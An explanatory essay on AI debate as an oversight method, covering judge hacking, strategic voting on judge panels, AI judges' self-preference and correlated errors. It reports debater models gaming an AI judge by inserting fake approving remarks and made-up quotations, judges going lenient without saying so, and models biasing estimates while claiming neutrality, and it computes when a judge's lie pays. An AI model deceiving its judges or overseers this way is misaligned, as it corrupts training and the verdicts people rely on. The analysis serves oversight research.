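# Pivotal votes and judge manipulation in AI debate

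## What AI debate is and what its judges decide

AI debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides which debater is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of human feedback. People can train an AI system by approving or rejecting its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. When the work is too complicated for them to do so, they approve an answer with a well-hidden flaw as readily as a correct one. A second system of equal ability, rewarded for finding the flaw, might help the judge see it.

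### The game

Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice has no reply about passports, the judge sides with Bob, who receives the reward.

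A debate follows one of many possible lines of argument and narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains, much as a novice who can't evaluate a Go master's moves can still count the score at the end. In the debate over Alaska and Bali, nobody mentions the beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through. The method assumes that two strong opponents will pick the line on which the answer depends. After training, the designer can skip the debate and just ask the system for its answer.

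Debate relies on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says it contains the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it's an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass, and Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to support each lie with another, so Alice can win by refuting any one of them. If the claim holds, two debaters who have both learnt to play as well as possible will both tell the truth, because that is the only way to win.

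Irving and colleagues said that whether it does hold is an empirical question. In their own toy test, a program that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Evidence from real arguments is more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people debates on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, after arranging for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but stayed roughly the same when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. AI judges improved less reliably. With no belief planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from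 about 85% to 79%, a drop that chance could explain.

On some questions, the honest debater is also at a disadvantage however well both sides play. Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* and looked for such cases. One example is a statement that is true only if every fact in a long list is true. The honest debater has to establish all of them, while the liar only has to avoid helping. If the debate is too short to get through the list, the verdict can be as wrong as the model allows.

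### When the verdict is the reward

A wrong verdict misleads whoever reads it, and if it is used in training, it teaches the debaters to repeat whatever won. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured how strong this effect can be. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and "reward hacking" means raising the reward without doing the task better.

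The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They kept those answers out of the training and used them to measure it. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, Bob, the same model as Alice in a different role, wrote a critique before the judge voted and received the remaining share, which is 0.25 in this example.

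Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while its true accuracy rose and then fell. Alice had learnt to add remarks written as if from the judge, or from an imaginary Bob who could find no fault. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such remarks. In one of them, on a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters, Alice arrived at the wrong total, added a note that Bob found the logic sound, and won the judge's vote. The judge's written evaluations also shrank, from around 3,000 words to 500.

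With Bob in the game, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training with the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points. That is a small gain, and the fraction is rough because the figure for true answers comes from a single training run. The more useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, since someone training a system on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there.

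The team also had to limit the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team then capped the visible critique at 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob could reason privately at any length. Even then Bob sometimes used bold type and emphatic language, and against a deliberately weakened judge it made up quotations from Alice's solution. Instructions to be honest didn't help. The team told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob learnt to attack them because training rewarded it for doing so.

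In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's shorter account under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about Bob lying, because only Alice's first answer goes into use. They want Bob to behave like a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. That seems right as long as Bob can't mislead the judge. They are less happy about the word limit, because it may also cut off the explanation of a subtle error. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on the true answers. Bob learnt to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but learnt only slowly to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. Recognising an error and getting this judge to see it were separate skills, which is a further reason for worry because debate needs both to work as hoped.

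### Judge hacking and judge manipulation

Alice and Bob engaged in judge hacking in these experiments, meaning that a debater exploited the judge's weaknesses to win without being right. A hacked judge reports what it believes, but the belief is wrong. In judge manipulation, the judge misreports its belief to obtain a verdict or a reward, even though it may have followed the debate perfectly. The judge in the Google DeepMind study had no reward to gain and no stake in who won, so the study is evidence only about hacking.

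Many wrong verdicts involve neither hacking nor manipulation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined twelve wrong verdicts on a logic task and found that eleven came from the judge's own logical errors, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The distinction matters to designers because the remedies differ. Better judges and tighter limits on debaters help against hacking and judge error. Voting rules and rewards that favor honesty can deter manipulation, but they don't prevent a judge's own mistakes.

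Formal work on AI debate has mostly given aims only to the debaters. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge is a fixed part of the rules, not a player. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), each debater wants to win, while the decision-maker wants only the better action. Judges with their own interests appear instead in the theory of juries and committees, which was not developed with AI debaters in mind.

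Hacking can nevertheless lead to manipulation. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters might bribe or coerce the judge. A debater who bribes the judge exploits a weakness by giving the judge a reason to lie, so the judge misreports without having misunderstood anything. An AI judge might need less than a bribe. If a debater's text persuades the judge that its real job is to protect one side, or that a particular verdict will earn it a better score, the judge may then misreport deliberately. That last step is conjecture, but Alice's habit of writing in the judge's voice is fairly close to it.

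### One judge, a panel, or separate questions

A dishonest judge's influence depends on how many other judges there are. With a single judge, the verdict is whatever that judge reports. Running the same model eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces random variation but doesn't remove weaknesses that all eight runs share.

A panel puts several judges on the same question and combines their votes. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one remedy for people's tendency to favor what they already believe. Carro and colleagues have since tried panels of people and panels of AI models.

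A designer can also give different judges different sub-questions. This builds on an idea in the original proposal, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes as breaking a problem down into "a manageable subtask". When one judge rules alone on a sub-question, no other judge can outvote a false report, and if the final answer depends on that sub-question, the falsehood carries through to it.

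### Votes that decide

The terms used here come from the study of voting, and a panel of three judges can illustrate them. Carla, Dev and Erin have read a debate between Alice and Bob about whether Alice's solution to a problem is correct. The decision rule, which turns the judges' votes into a verdict, is majority, so the side with at least two votes wins. A sincere vote is one for the side the judge believes is right, based on the judge's own information. Carla believes Alice is right, while Dev and Erin believe Bob is. If all three vote sincerely, Bob wins two to one.

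Erin's vote is pivotal, meaning that the verdict would change if Erin's vote changed and the others stayed the same. Dev's vote is also pivotal, but Carla's is not, since Erin and Dev agree. Suppose Erin wants Alice to win regardless of the truth. Erin can cast a strategic vote, which is one chosen for its effect on the verdict given how the others are likely to vote. If Erin votes for Alice, Alice wins by two to one. If Carla had also sided with Bob, Bob would still have won despite Erin's dishonest vote, by two to one instead of three to nothing.

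The outcome depends on the decision rule as much as on the votes. If Alice's solution needs all three votes to be accepted, Dev's objection is enough to block it, and Erin's lie doesn't change the result. But under this rule, any judge who wants Bob to win can make that happen alone by voting against Alice's solution.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for AI voters, checks mechanically whether a lie benefits the voter. It computes the result of the sincere vote and of every other vote the voter could cast, then compares the results by the voter's true preferences. This distinguishes lies that help the voter from those that don't, since a voter may attempt a manipulation, misread the voting rule and gain nothing.

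A judge with good motives may still vote strategically. Suppose a debater has hacked Carla so that Carla always votes for Alice. Erin knows this and wants only the right verdict. Dev is right 80% of the time and Erin 60%, their errors are independent, and half of all solutions are correct. If Erin votes sincerely, the panel is right 70% of the time, because it accepts far too many bad solutions. If Erin always votes for Bob, whatever Erin thinks of the debate, the vote cancels Carla's and Dev decides, so the panel is right 80% of the time. Hacking one judge can therefore give an honest colleague a reason to misreport. The misreport improves the verdict here, but it would do damage if Erin were mistaken about Carla.

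A decision rule is strategy-proof if no judge with preferences of a stated kind ever gains by misreporting under it. Whether a rule meets this definition depends on both the judges' preferences and what they are asked to report. If three people are asked which side they want to win, majority rule is strategy-proof for anyone who cares only about who wins, since voting for the other side can never help one's own. If they are instead asked which side they believe is right, as judges in a debate are, majority rule is no longer strategy-proof. Erin gained by lying both when she was Alice's partisan and when she wanted the truth. A designer who reads that majority rule is strategy-proof should check which question the voters in the theorem were answering.

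## When one vote decides and what a judge could gain by it

Erin's lie worked only because Carla and Dev disagreed. A judge who votes in secret doesn't know whether the others have split evenly, so the temptation to lie depends on how often such splits happen.

### The chance of an even split

Suppose n judges decide by majority, with n odd so that the panel can't tie. Erin's vote is pivotal only if the other n − 1 judges divide equally. Suppose also that each of them votes sincerely, is right with probability p, and makes mistakes independently of the rest. Let k be half their number, (n − 1)/2. The probability that k particular judges are right and the other k are wrong is pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵏ. There are C(n − 1, k) ways to choose which k judges are right, where C counts the possible selections. Multiplying the two gives:

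chance of a pivotal vote = C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × p^((n − 1)/2) × (1 − p)^((n − 1)/2)

On a panel of three where each judge is right 80% of the time, the other two can split one against one in two ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so Erin decides 32% of verdicts. On a panel of seven, the other six can split three against three in 20 ways, each with probability 0.16³, or about 0.0041, so Erin decides 8.2% of verdicts. If the question is so hard that the others are only guessing, she decides 50% of verdicts on the panel of three and 31% on the panel of seven.

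| Judges on the panel | Others right 50% of the time | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.049 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.082 | 0.015 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.0015 |

The top row describes most debate research so far. Carro and colleagues note that existing experiments use a single judge per debate. Their own panels had three to seven members.

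In the formula, p and 1 − p have the same exponent, so the chance that one vote decides the debate is the same whichever debater is right. Erin can therefore use the same number even after she has read the debate and formed a view.

Estimates based on average accuracy can understate how often one vote decides, though. Suppose every judge is certain to be right on 60% of questions and can only guess on the other 40%. The judges are still right 80% of the time overall, but on a panel of seven Erin now decides 12.5% of verdicts, up from 8.2% when every judge was 80% accurate on every question. Erin can probably also tell which questions are hard, and on those Erin's vote decides 31% of the time. Debate is meant for hard questions, so a designer should be wary of a reassuring figure based on average accuracy.

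### Banzhaf's index and Penrose's square root

The column for judges who guess gives what political scientists call the Banzhaf index, after John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965. Lionel Penrose had arrived at the same idea in 1946. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) defines it as the probability that one vote is decisive when everyone votes independently and at random, with even odds for each side. This equals the share of the ways the others could vote in which the remaining vote decides the outcome. Carla and Dev can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so Erin's index is one half.

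The index is most useful when votes have different weights, as they might if a designer gave more votes to judges with better records. Gelman and colleagues describe four voting blocs with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three larger blocs make a majority, so each of those three decides the result half the time, and the smallest bloc never does. On a panel weighted like this, corrupting the judge with 12 votes would achieve no more than corrupting the judge with 6.

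Penrose also worked out how the chance of a decisive vote changes as an equally weighted body grows. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011) retrace his argument in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*. They set p to one half in the formula above and replace the factorials in C with a standard approximation for large numbers. The chance then comes to about √(2/(πn)). For seven judges that gives 0.30, already close to the exact 0.31. Since the chance falls with the square root of n, a designer needs four times as many judges to halve it.

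When every judge is guessing, the chance that one vote decides falls slowly as the panel grows. By the exact formula, it takes 65 judges to bring that chance below 0.1, compared with seven when each judge is right 80% of the time. The difference comes from a factor of 4p(1 − p), where p is a judge's accuracy, which multiplies the coin-flip figure once for every two judges added. At 50% accuracy the factor is 1 and has no effect. At 80% it is 0.64, so the chance shrinks much faster than a square root would suggest. Larger panels therefore give much less protection on hard questions, where judges are close to guessing, than on easy ones.

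The square-root result may not describe real voters, either. Gelman and colleagues tested it on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/n, because large electorates produced fewer close results than coin-flipping would. A simple model gives the same pattern for panels. If the probability that a judge sides with Alice varies from question to question, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance that the other judges split evenly is exactly 1/n, or about 0.14 for seven judges.

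So a dishonest judge on a panel of seven could have a 0.08, 0.14 or 0.31 chance of casting the deciding vote, depending on which assumption holds. None of these numbers comes from a panel of AI judges, whose errors also tend to be correlated. Before relying on any of these numbers, a designer should measure how often the actual panel splits.

### Open counts and averaged votes

If judges vote in turn and can see the count, the last judge knows before voting whether their vote will decide the verdict. On a panel of seven, it will if the first six votes are split three to three, but not if they are split four to two.

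With judges who are right 80% of the time, the count is tied before the last vote in 8.2% of debates, whether the count is open or secret. With an open count, though, the last judge knows which debates those are. Under secret voting, a judge who wants Alice to win has to lie every time Bob seems right, and risks exposure each time even though the lie usually doesn't change the result. With an open count, the same judge can vote sincerely in nearly every debate, build up a good record, and lie only when it changes the result. Deliberation, which Carro and colleagues tried alongside independent voting, could reveal some of the same information.

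The designer can also avoid having a decisive vote by averaging the votes. The Google DeepMind experiments averaged eight votes, so each vote moved Alice's reward by one eighth, whatever the other seven were. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines a voter's power as the probability of an outcome if the voter votes for it, minus the probability if the voter votes against it. Under majority rule with n odd, this difference is the probability that the vote is pivotal. If the reward is the average of the votes, the equivalent difference in expected reward is always 1/n.

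With seven judges, averaging lets each one move the reward by 1/7, or about 0.14. That is more influence than a secret majority vote gives a judge when the others are right 80% of the time, and less than half of what it gives when they are guessing. The two systems give equal influence when the others are right about 74% of the time. Averaging helps most when judges can see the count, because a judge who sees the others split three to three can still move the reward by only a seventh. But a judge whose vote couldn't change the majority can also move the reward by a seventh, so every lie has some effect.

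On these grounds, averaging looks like the better choice for training on questions that judges find hard. It is less helpful to someone who needs a final yes-or-no answer.

### When lying pays

Whether a lie is worthwhile depends on the gain from swinging the verdict and the risk of getting caught. A judge who cares only about the verdict and the penalty profits from lying, on average, when:

pivotal chance × gain > chance of detection × penalty

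Suppose Erin values a win for Alice at 10, the designer detects 5% of lies, and the penalty is 20. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so Erin expects to gain by lying whenever her chance of being pivotal is above 0.1.

| Panel of seven | Influence | Expected gain | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret votes, others right 80% of the time | 0.082 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Secret votes, reward is the average | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 |
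| Secret votes, others guessing | 0.31 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Open count, tied 3–3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

When seven judges vote secretly and Erin's colleagues are fairly accurate, she does better to vote honestly. Seven is the smallest odd panel for which this is true, since with five judges her expected gain from lying is 1.5, which is more than the expected penalty. If Erin can see that the other votes are split three to three, her gain from lying is ten times the expected penalty. To deter lying in that case, the designer would have to detect half of all lies or raise the penalty to 200. The row for averaged rewards assumes that Erin values a seventh of the reward at a seventh of 10.

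A wrong vote doesn't prove that a judge lied, because honest judges who are right 80% of the time are still wrong in one vote out of five. A designer who can only compare votes with the correct answer and penalise the wrong ones will penalise honest judges too. The penalty therefore deters Erin only to the extent that lying makes her more likely to receive it. Voting against a belief that is right 80% of the time raises the chance of a wrong vote from 20% to 80%, or by 60 percentage points. To make lying add 5 percentage points to her risk of a penalty, the designer would have to establish the truth in about one debate out of twelve, which is hard when the questions were chosen because nobody can easily check the answers.

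The number of verdicts also matters, because training may use millions. Suppose one judge on a panel of seven votes for the debater in Alice's seat in every one of a million debates, while the other six are honest and right 80% of the time. If Alice is right in half of the debates, the judge votes against its own belief about 500,000 times and reverses about 41,000 verdicts. Some reversals correct a mistake, but overall, wrong verdicts rise from about 33,000 to 58,000. All of the reversals also favour the same seat, so they form a pattern that models can learn in training.

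A long run of lies also gives the designer more chances to catch the judge. If each lie has a 5% chance of detection and the designer removes the judge at the first detection, the judge tells an average of 19 undetected lies. Those lies reverse one or two verdicts in secret voting and 19 with an open count, where the judge lies only at a tie.

### What the judge wants

The gain of 10 stood for whatever Erin wanted. Judges can want different things, and some motives don't depend on a pivotal vote.

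A judge who wants the truth usually has no reason to lie. If the other judges are honest and equally good, and they split evenly, the judge's own opinion is the best remaining evidence. The exception is a judge who expects the others to be wrong in a predictable way, as when Erin cancelled the vote of Carla, who had been hacked.

A partisan judge gains whenever the side they favour wins, and the condition above fits this case best. The judge might be loyal to a company, hold a view about the subject of the debate, or want to protect one of the debaters.

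Payment can work in two ways. If someone outside the panel pays for a verdict, the judge earns the money only by delivering it, so the pivotal chance still matters. If the payment is for the vote itself, the judge earns it even when outvoted six to one. In that case the condition needs another term:

pivotal chance × gain from the verdict + gain from the vote itself > chance of detection × penalty

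A payment of 2 for the vote would make lying worthwhile even in the seven-judge case with secret votes, since 0.82 + 2 is well above 1. A larger panel wouldn't help, because it would reduce only the 0.82.

A good score may influence an AI judge's vote as a payment would. Designers can also train judges, perhaps by rewarding agreement with a reference answer or with the rest of the panel. A judge trained to agree with the panel gains by guessing how the others will vote, whether or not its own vote decides the outcome.

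### When honest verdicts teach the wrong lesson

A judge may also want the debaters to improve. That motive is hardly corrupt, but it can lead the judge to vote against its own belief. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal.

Demski asked what would happen if judges simply ruled for the answer that seemed more likely to be true. Demski's example was a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. In a good debate, one debater states the total and the sum of each half of the list. If the opponent disputes one half, the debaters split that half again, and so on until only two numbers are left and the judge can check their sum.

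An honest judge gives the debaters little reason to do any of this. If the judge doesn't trust them, the debate yields one verified sum and many unverified ones, which isn't enough to settle the total. If the judge does trust them, it sides with the first debater and suspects the second of lying, because well-trained debaters who answer first will usually pick the true answer. Even when the second debater exposes a real error, the judge may reasonably think it a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, catching one in a lie is weak evidence of who is right. An honest judge therefore doesn't reward catching lies, and the debaters don't learn to look for them.

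Demski's other candidates had problems too. If judges accept every statement that nobody has refuted, the debater with the last word wins. If judges rule against the first debater caught in a falsehood, the safest strategy is to say that the total is 92 and refuse to explain.

Christiano's answer made the ruling depend on how many steps of the debate were left. With no steps left, the judge makes a best guess. If more steps remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its speaker could have defended it in a debate one step shorter. A debater who gives reasons then beats one who refuses, because the opponent could have attacked those reasons and didn't. If the opponent did attack, the judge had to rule only on the disputed claim and ignore the original question under the rules OpenAI used at the end of 2019.

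Christiano granted that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors, and only roughly true later. Christiano called how much a judge should infer from an unchallenged claim "basically the open research question". After reading OpenAI's written rules, Demski said they were what had been missing, but that some confusion remained. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, thought judges should just give their honest opinion. Kosoy proposed training the debaters on human debates first, to address the early stage when the assumption is false, and assigning one debater to "yes" and the other to "no" from the start. Demski agreed that assigning sides would greatly reduce the problem, since the judge could no longer assume that the first speaker had picked the truth.

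Whether a judge's vote counts as manipulation depends on which question the judge was asked. Suppose a judge believes Alice's total is right but votes for Bob because Alice refused to explain it. If the designer asked which answer is right, the judge has misreported, and anyone who relies on the verdict is worse off. If the designer asked who won under Christiano's rules, the same vote may be sincere. A designer who wants judges to reward good argument should say so in the instructions, because otherwise well-meaning judges may each do it in their own way.

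### Whether AI judges have a stake in the verdict

Human judges have interests of their own, but it is less obvious that an AI judge would care who wins. Google DeepMind takes the possibility seriously in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out its safety plans. The company's main worry about judges is collusion, in which a judge with bad aims chooses not to flag bad behaviour by the model it oversees.

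The paper's first proposal is to use the previous generation of AI, which the developer has already aligned, to judge the new one. Such a judge should try its best. The paper notes that this works only if the earlier model really is aligned. A developer who is planning for the case where alignment has failed can't assume that. An older model will also often be weaker, and the Google DeepMind mathematics experiments showed how easily a strong debater can hack a weaker judge.

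For judges that may be misaligned, the paper suggests choosing models that can't collude, and testing for this by measuring how well they understand their own situation and reason strategically. It also argues that even a capable judge would have to overlook a bad habit reliably to protect it from training. If the judge overlooks the habit only half the time, penalizing it the other half is probably enough to train it away. For the same reason, the 25,000 additional wrong verdicts may not teach debaters to lie if lying still loses most of the time. The danger is greatest for dishonest arguments that already win about as often as honest ones.

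There is fairly good evidence that current models favour answers from their own family, though the effect is modest. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pairing in both orders, for 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so even a fair judge would prefer them. To separate favouritism from quality, the study compared how well each family's answers did with that family's judge and with the other three judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma), and by 6.7 overall.

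The result held when the researchers used human ratings to control for quality. But it may come more from familiarity with the text than from favoring the family itself. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this removed 61% of the effect. The order of the answers also mattered a great deal, with judges changing their choice in 55.4% of cases when the same two answers were swapped. All four families date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

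Earlier studies of self-preference, where a model judges its own answers, call for more caution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. After allowing for this, they found that only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much self-preference is deserved, because stronger models write better answers. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge did badly at the task itself, which is a concern for debate because it is meant for tasks beyond the judge's ability. Letting judges reason at length before ruling reduced harmful self-preference.

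Self-preference also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some weaker Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the results, the bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which are smaller models.

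Knowing its own identity may also affect how a judge votes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associated their own names with good words. The preference disappeared when models had no cue to their identity and came back when the researchers told them which model they were. Word associations are weak evidence about verdicts, but hiding the identities of both judge and debaters is easy and seems worth doing.

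In many debates, family preference can't favour either side. When Alice and Bob are copies of one model, as in the Google DeepMind experiments, a judge from the same family is related to both. The preference could matter when the debaters come from different companies, or when one defends an AI system's work against a critic from another family. Using the previous generation of a model as judge doesn't remove the preference, since both generations belong to the same family.

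We should expect a judge with a stake in the verdict to respond to its consequences as well. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a sentence about consequences to the judge's instructions. Three open-weight models judged whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. In some runs they read that low scores would lead to the model under review being retrained or shut down, and in others that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. On two safety benchmarks, the judges became more lenient by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. One judge, a reasoning model, never mentioned the consequences in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning wouldn't have exposed the shift.

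The results don't fit well with the idea that the judges were protecting a fellow model. The largest shift came when the stakes were release to millions of users, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. In that condition, one judge's detection of subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Results on one of the two benchmarks were mixed, and some judges became slightly stricter. The experiment also had no comparison sentence of similar length that left out the stakes. The judges may have reacted to talk of a safety programme in general rather than to the outcome itself.

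*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger signs of a stake. It tested whether models' own values bias their answers by asking for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioning that a number above or below some threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would send the money, and Claude models often did so while stating in their reasoning that the estimate was unbiased. In a task closer to judging, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o.

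*The Quiet Bundling*, an analysis of coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, found by contrast that the agents didn't rate their own company's code more favourably. The tasks differ, so both findings may be right. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that many of the biases they found are small and some of their tasks artificial. The results of their donation task could also reflect a tendency to please the user, who presumably prefers the good cause. Still, a model that adjusts an estimate to bring about an outcome while claiming to be neutral acts much like a manipulative judge, whether or not it does so deliberately.

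If a bias makes a judge 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for one side, that side's chance of winning rises by 6.7 points multiplied by the chance that the judge's vote is pivotal. A sole judge is always pivotal, so the increase is the full 6.7 points. One biased judge among seven adds about half a point when the others are each right 80% of the time, and about two points when they are guessing. But if all seven judges belong to the favoured family and share the bias, the family's debater wins an otherwise even contest about 64% of the time.

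## Choosing judges whose errors differ

A panel magnifies any bias that all its members share, but the usual argument for panels relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that judges err independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as covering a choice between two answers made by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each judge is right with the same probability p, above one half, and that the judges err independently, so learning that Carla is wrong about a debate reveals nothing about whether Dev is wrong too.

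Larger panels are therefore right more often than smaller ones, and a huge panel is almost certain to be right. Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* calls these the growing-reliability thesis and the infallibility thesis. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of a panel of seven is right 96.7% of the time. If each judge is right only 60% of the time, a panel of three is right 64.8% of the time and a panel of seven 71.0%.

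The theorem also implies that larger panels are less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If an argument is misleading enough that each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of a seven-judge panel 29.0%, so a debater using that argument would prefer the larger panel.

Even if judges who read the same debate err independently on each question, the other assumption fails, because on some questions most judges are more likely to be wrong than right. The judges in the earlier example, who are certain to be right on 60% of questions and guess on the rest, do guess independently, and each is right 80% of the time overall. But a majority vote among guessers is no more accurate than a single guess, so a panel of seven or seven hundred of these judges is still right 80% of the time.

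### The effective number of votes

A designer can measure how far a panel falls short of independence by scoring each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct vote on each question, then averaging the correlation between judges' scores over all pairs of judges. This average, φ, is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

Now take the share of the panel that errs on a question, and ask how much it varies from one question to the next. If v is the variance of one judge's score, the variance of the share for k equally accurate judges is (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ). For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

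effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys, where neighbours tend to give similar answers and so count as fewer independent respondents than the number interviewed. For nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.45, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.45) = 9 / 4.6, or about 2. Adding more judges of the same sort barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/φ, which here is 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

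The formula describes how much the votes vary but doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. The judges who guess on 40% of questions have an error correlation of 0.375, so nine of them have 2.25 effective votes, yet their majority is no more accurate than any one of them. A low effective number of votes indicates that the panel's size is misleading, but a designer still has to measure accuracy separately.

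### What nine AI judges were worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main data came from three sets of short reading puzzles. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people labelled each puzzle, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two AI answers, which is the closest of the four tasks to judging a debate. Each test used 1,000 questions.

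| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

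The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, since a designer needs the right answers to identify the best judge. The best judge also varied by test, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on SNLI. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. That gain is useful but small for eight extra judges, and the first five judges already supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes.

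Shared difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli grouped questions by how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within the groups. If this kind of difficulty were the only cause, the average correlation would be 0.06, but it was 0.39. The test isn't quite conclusive, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every model, though a panel of models couldn't correct the errors on such questions anyway.

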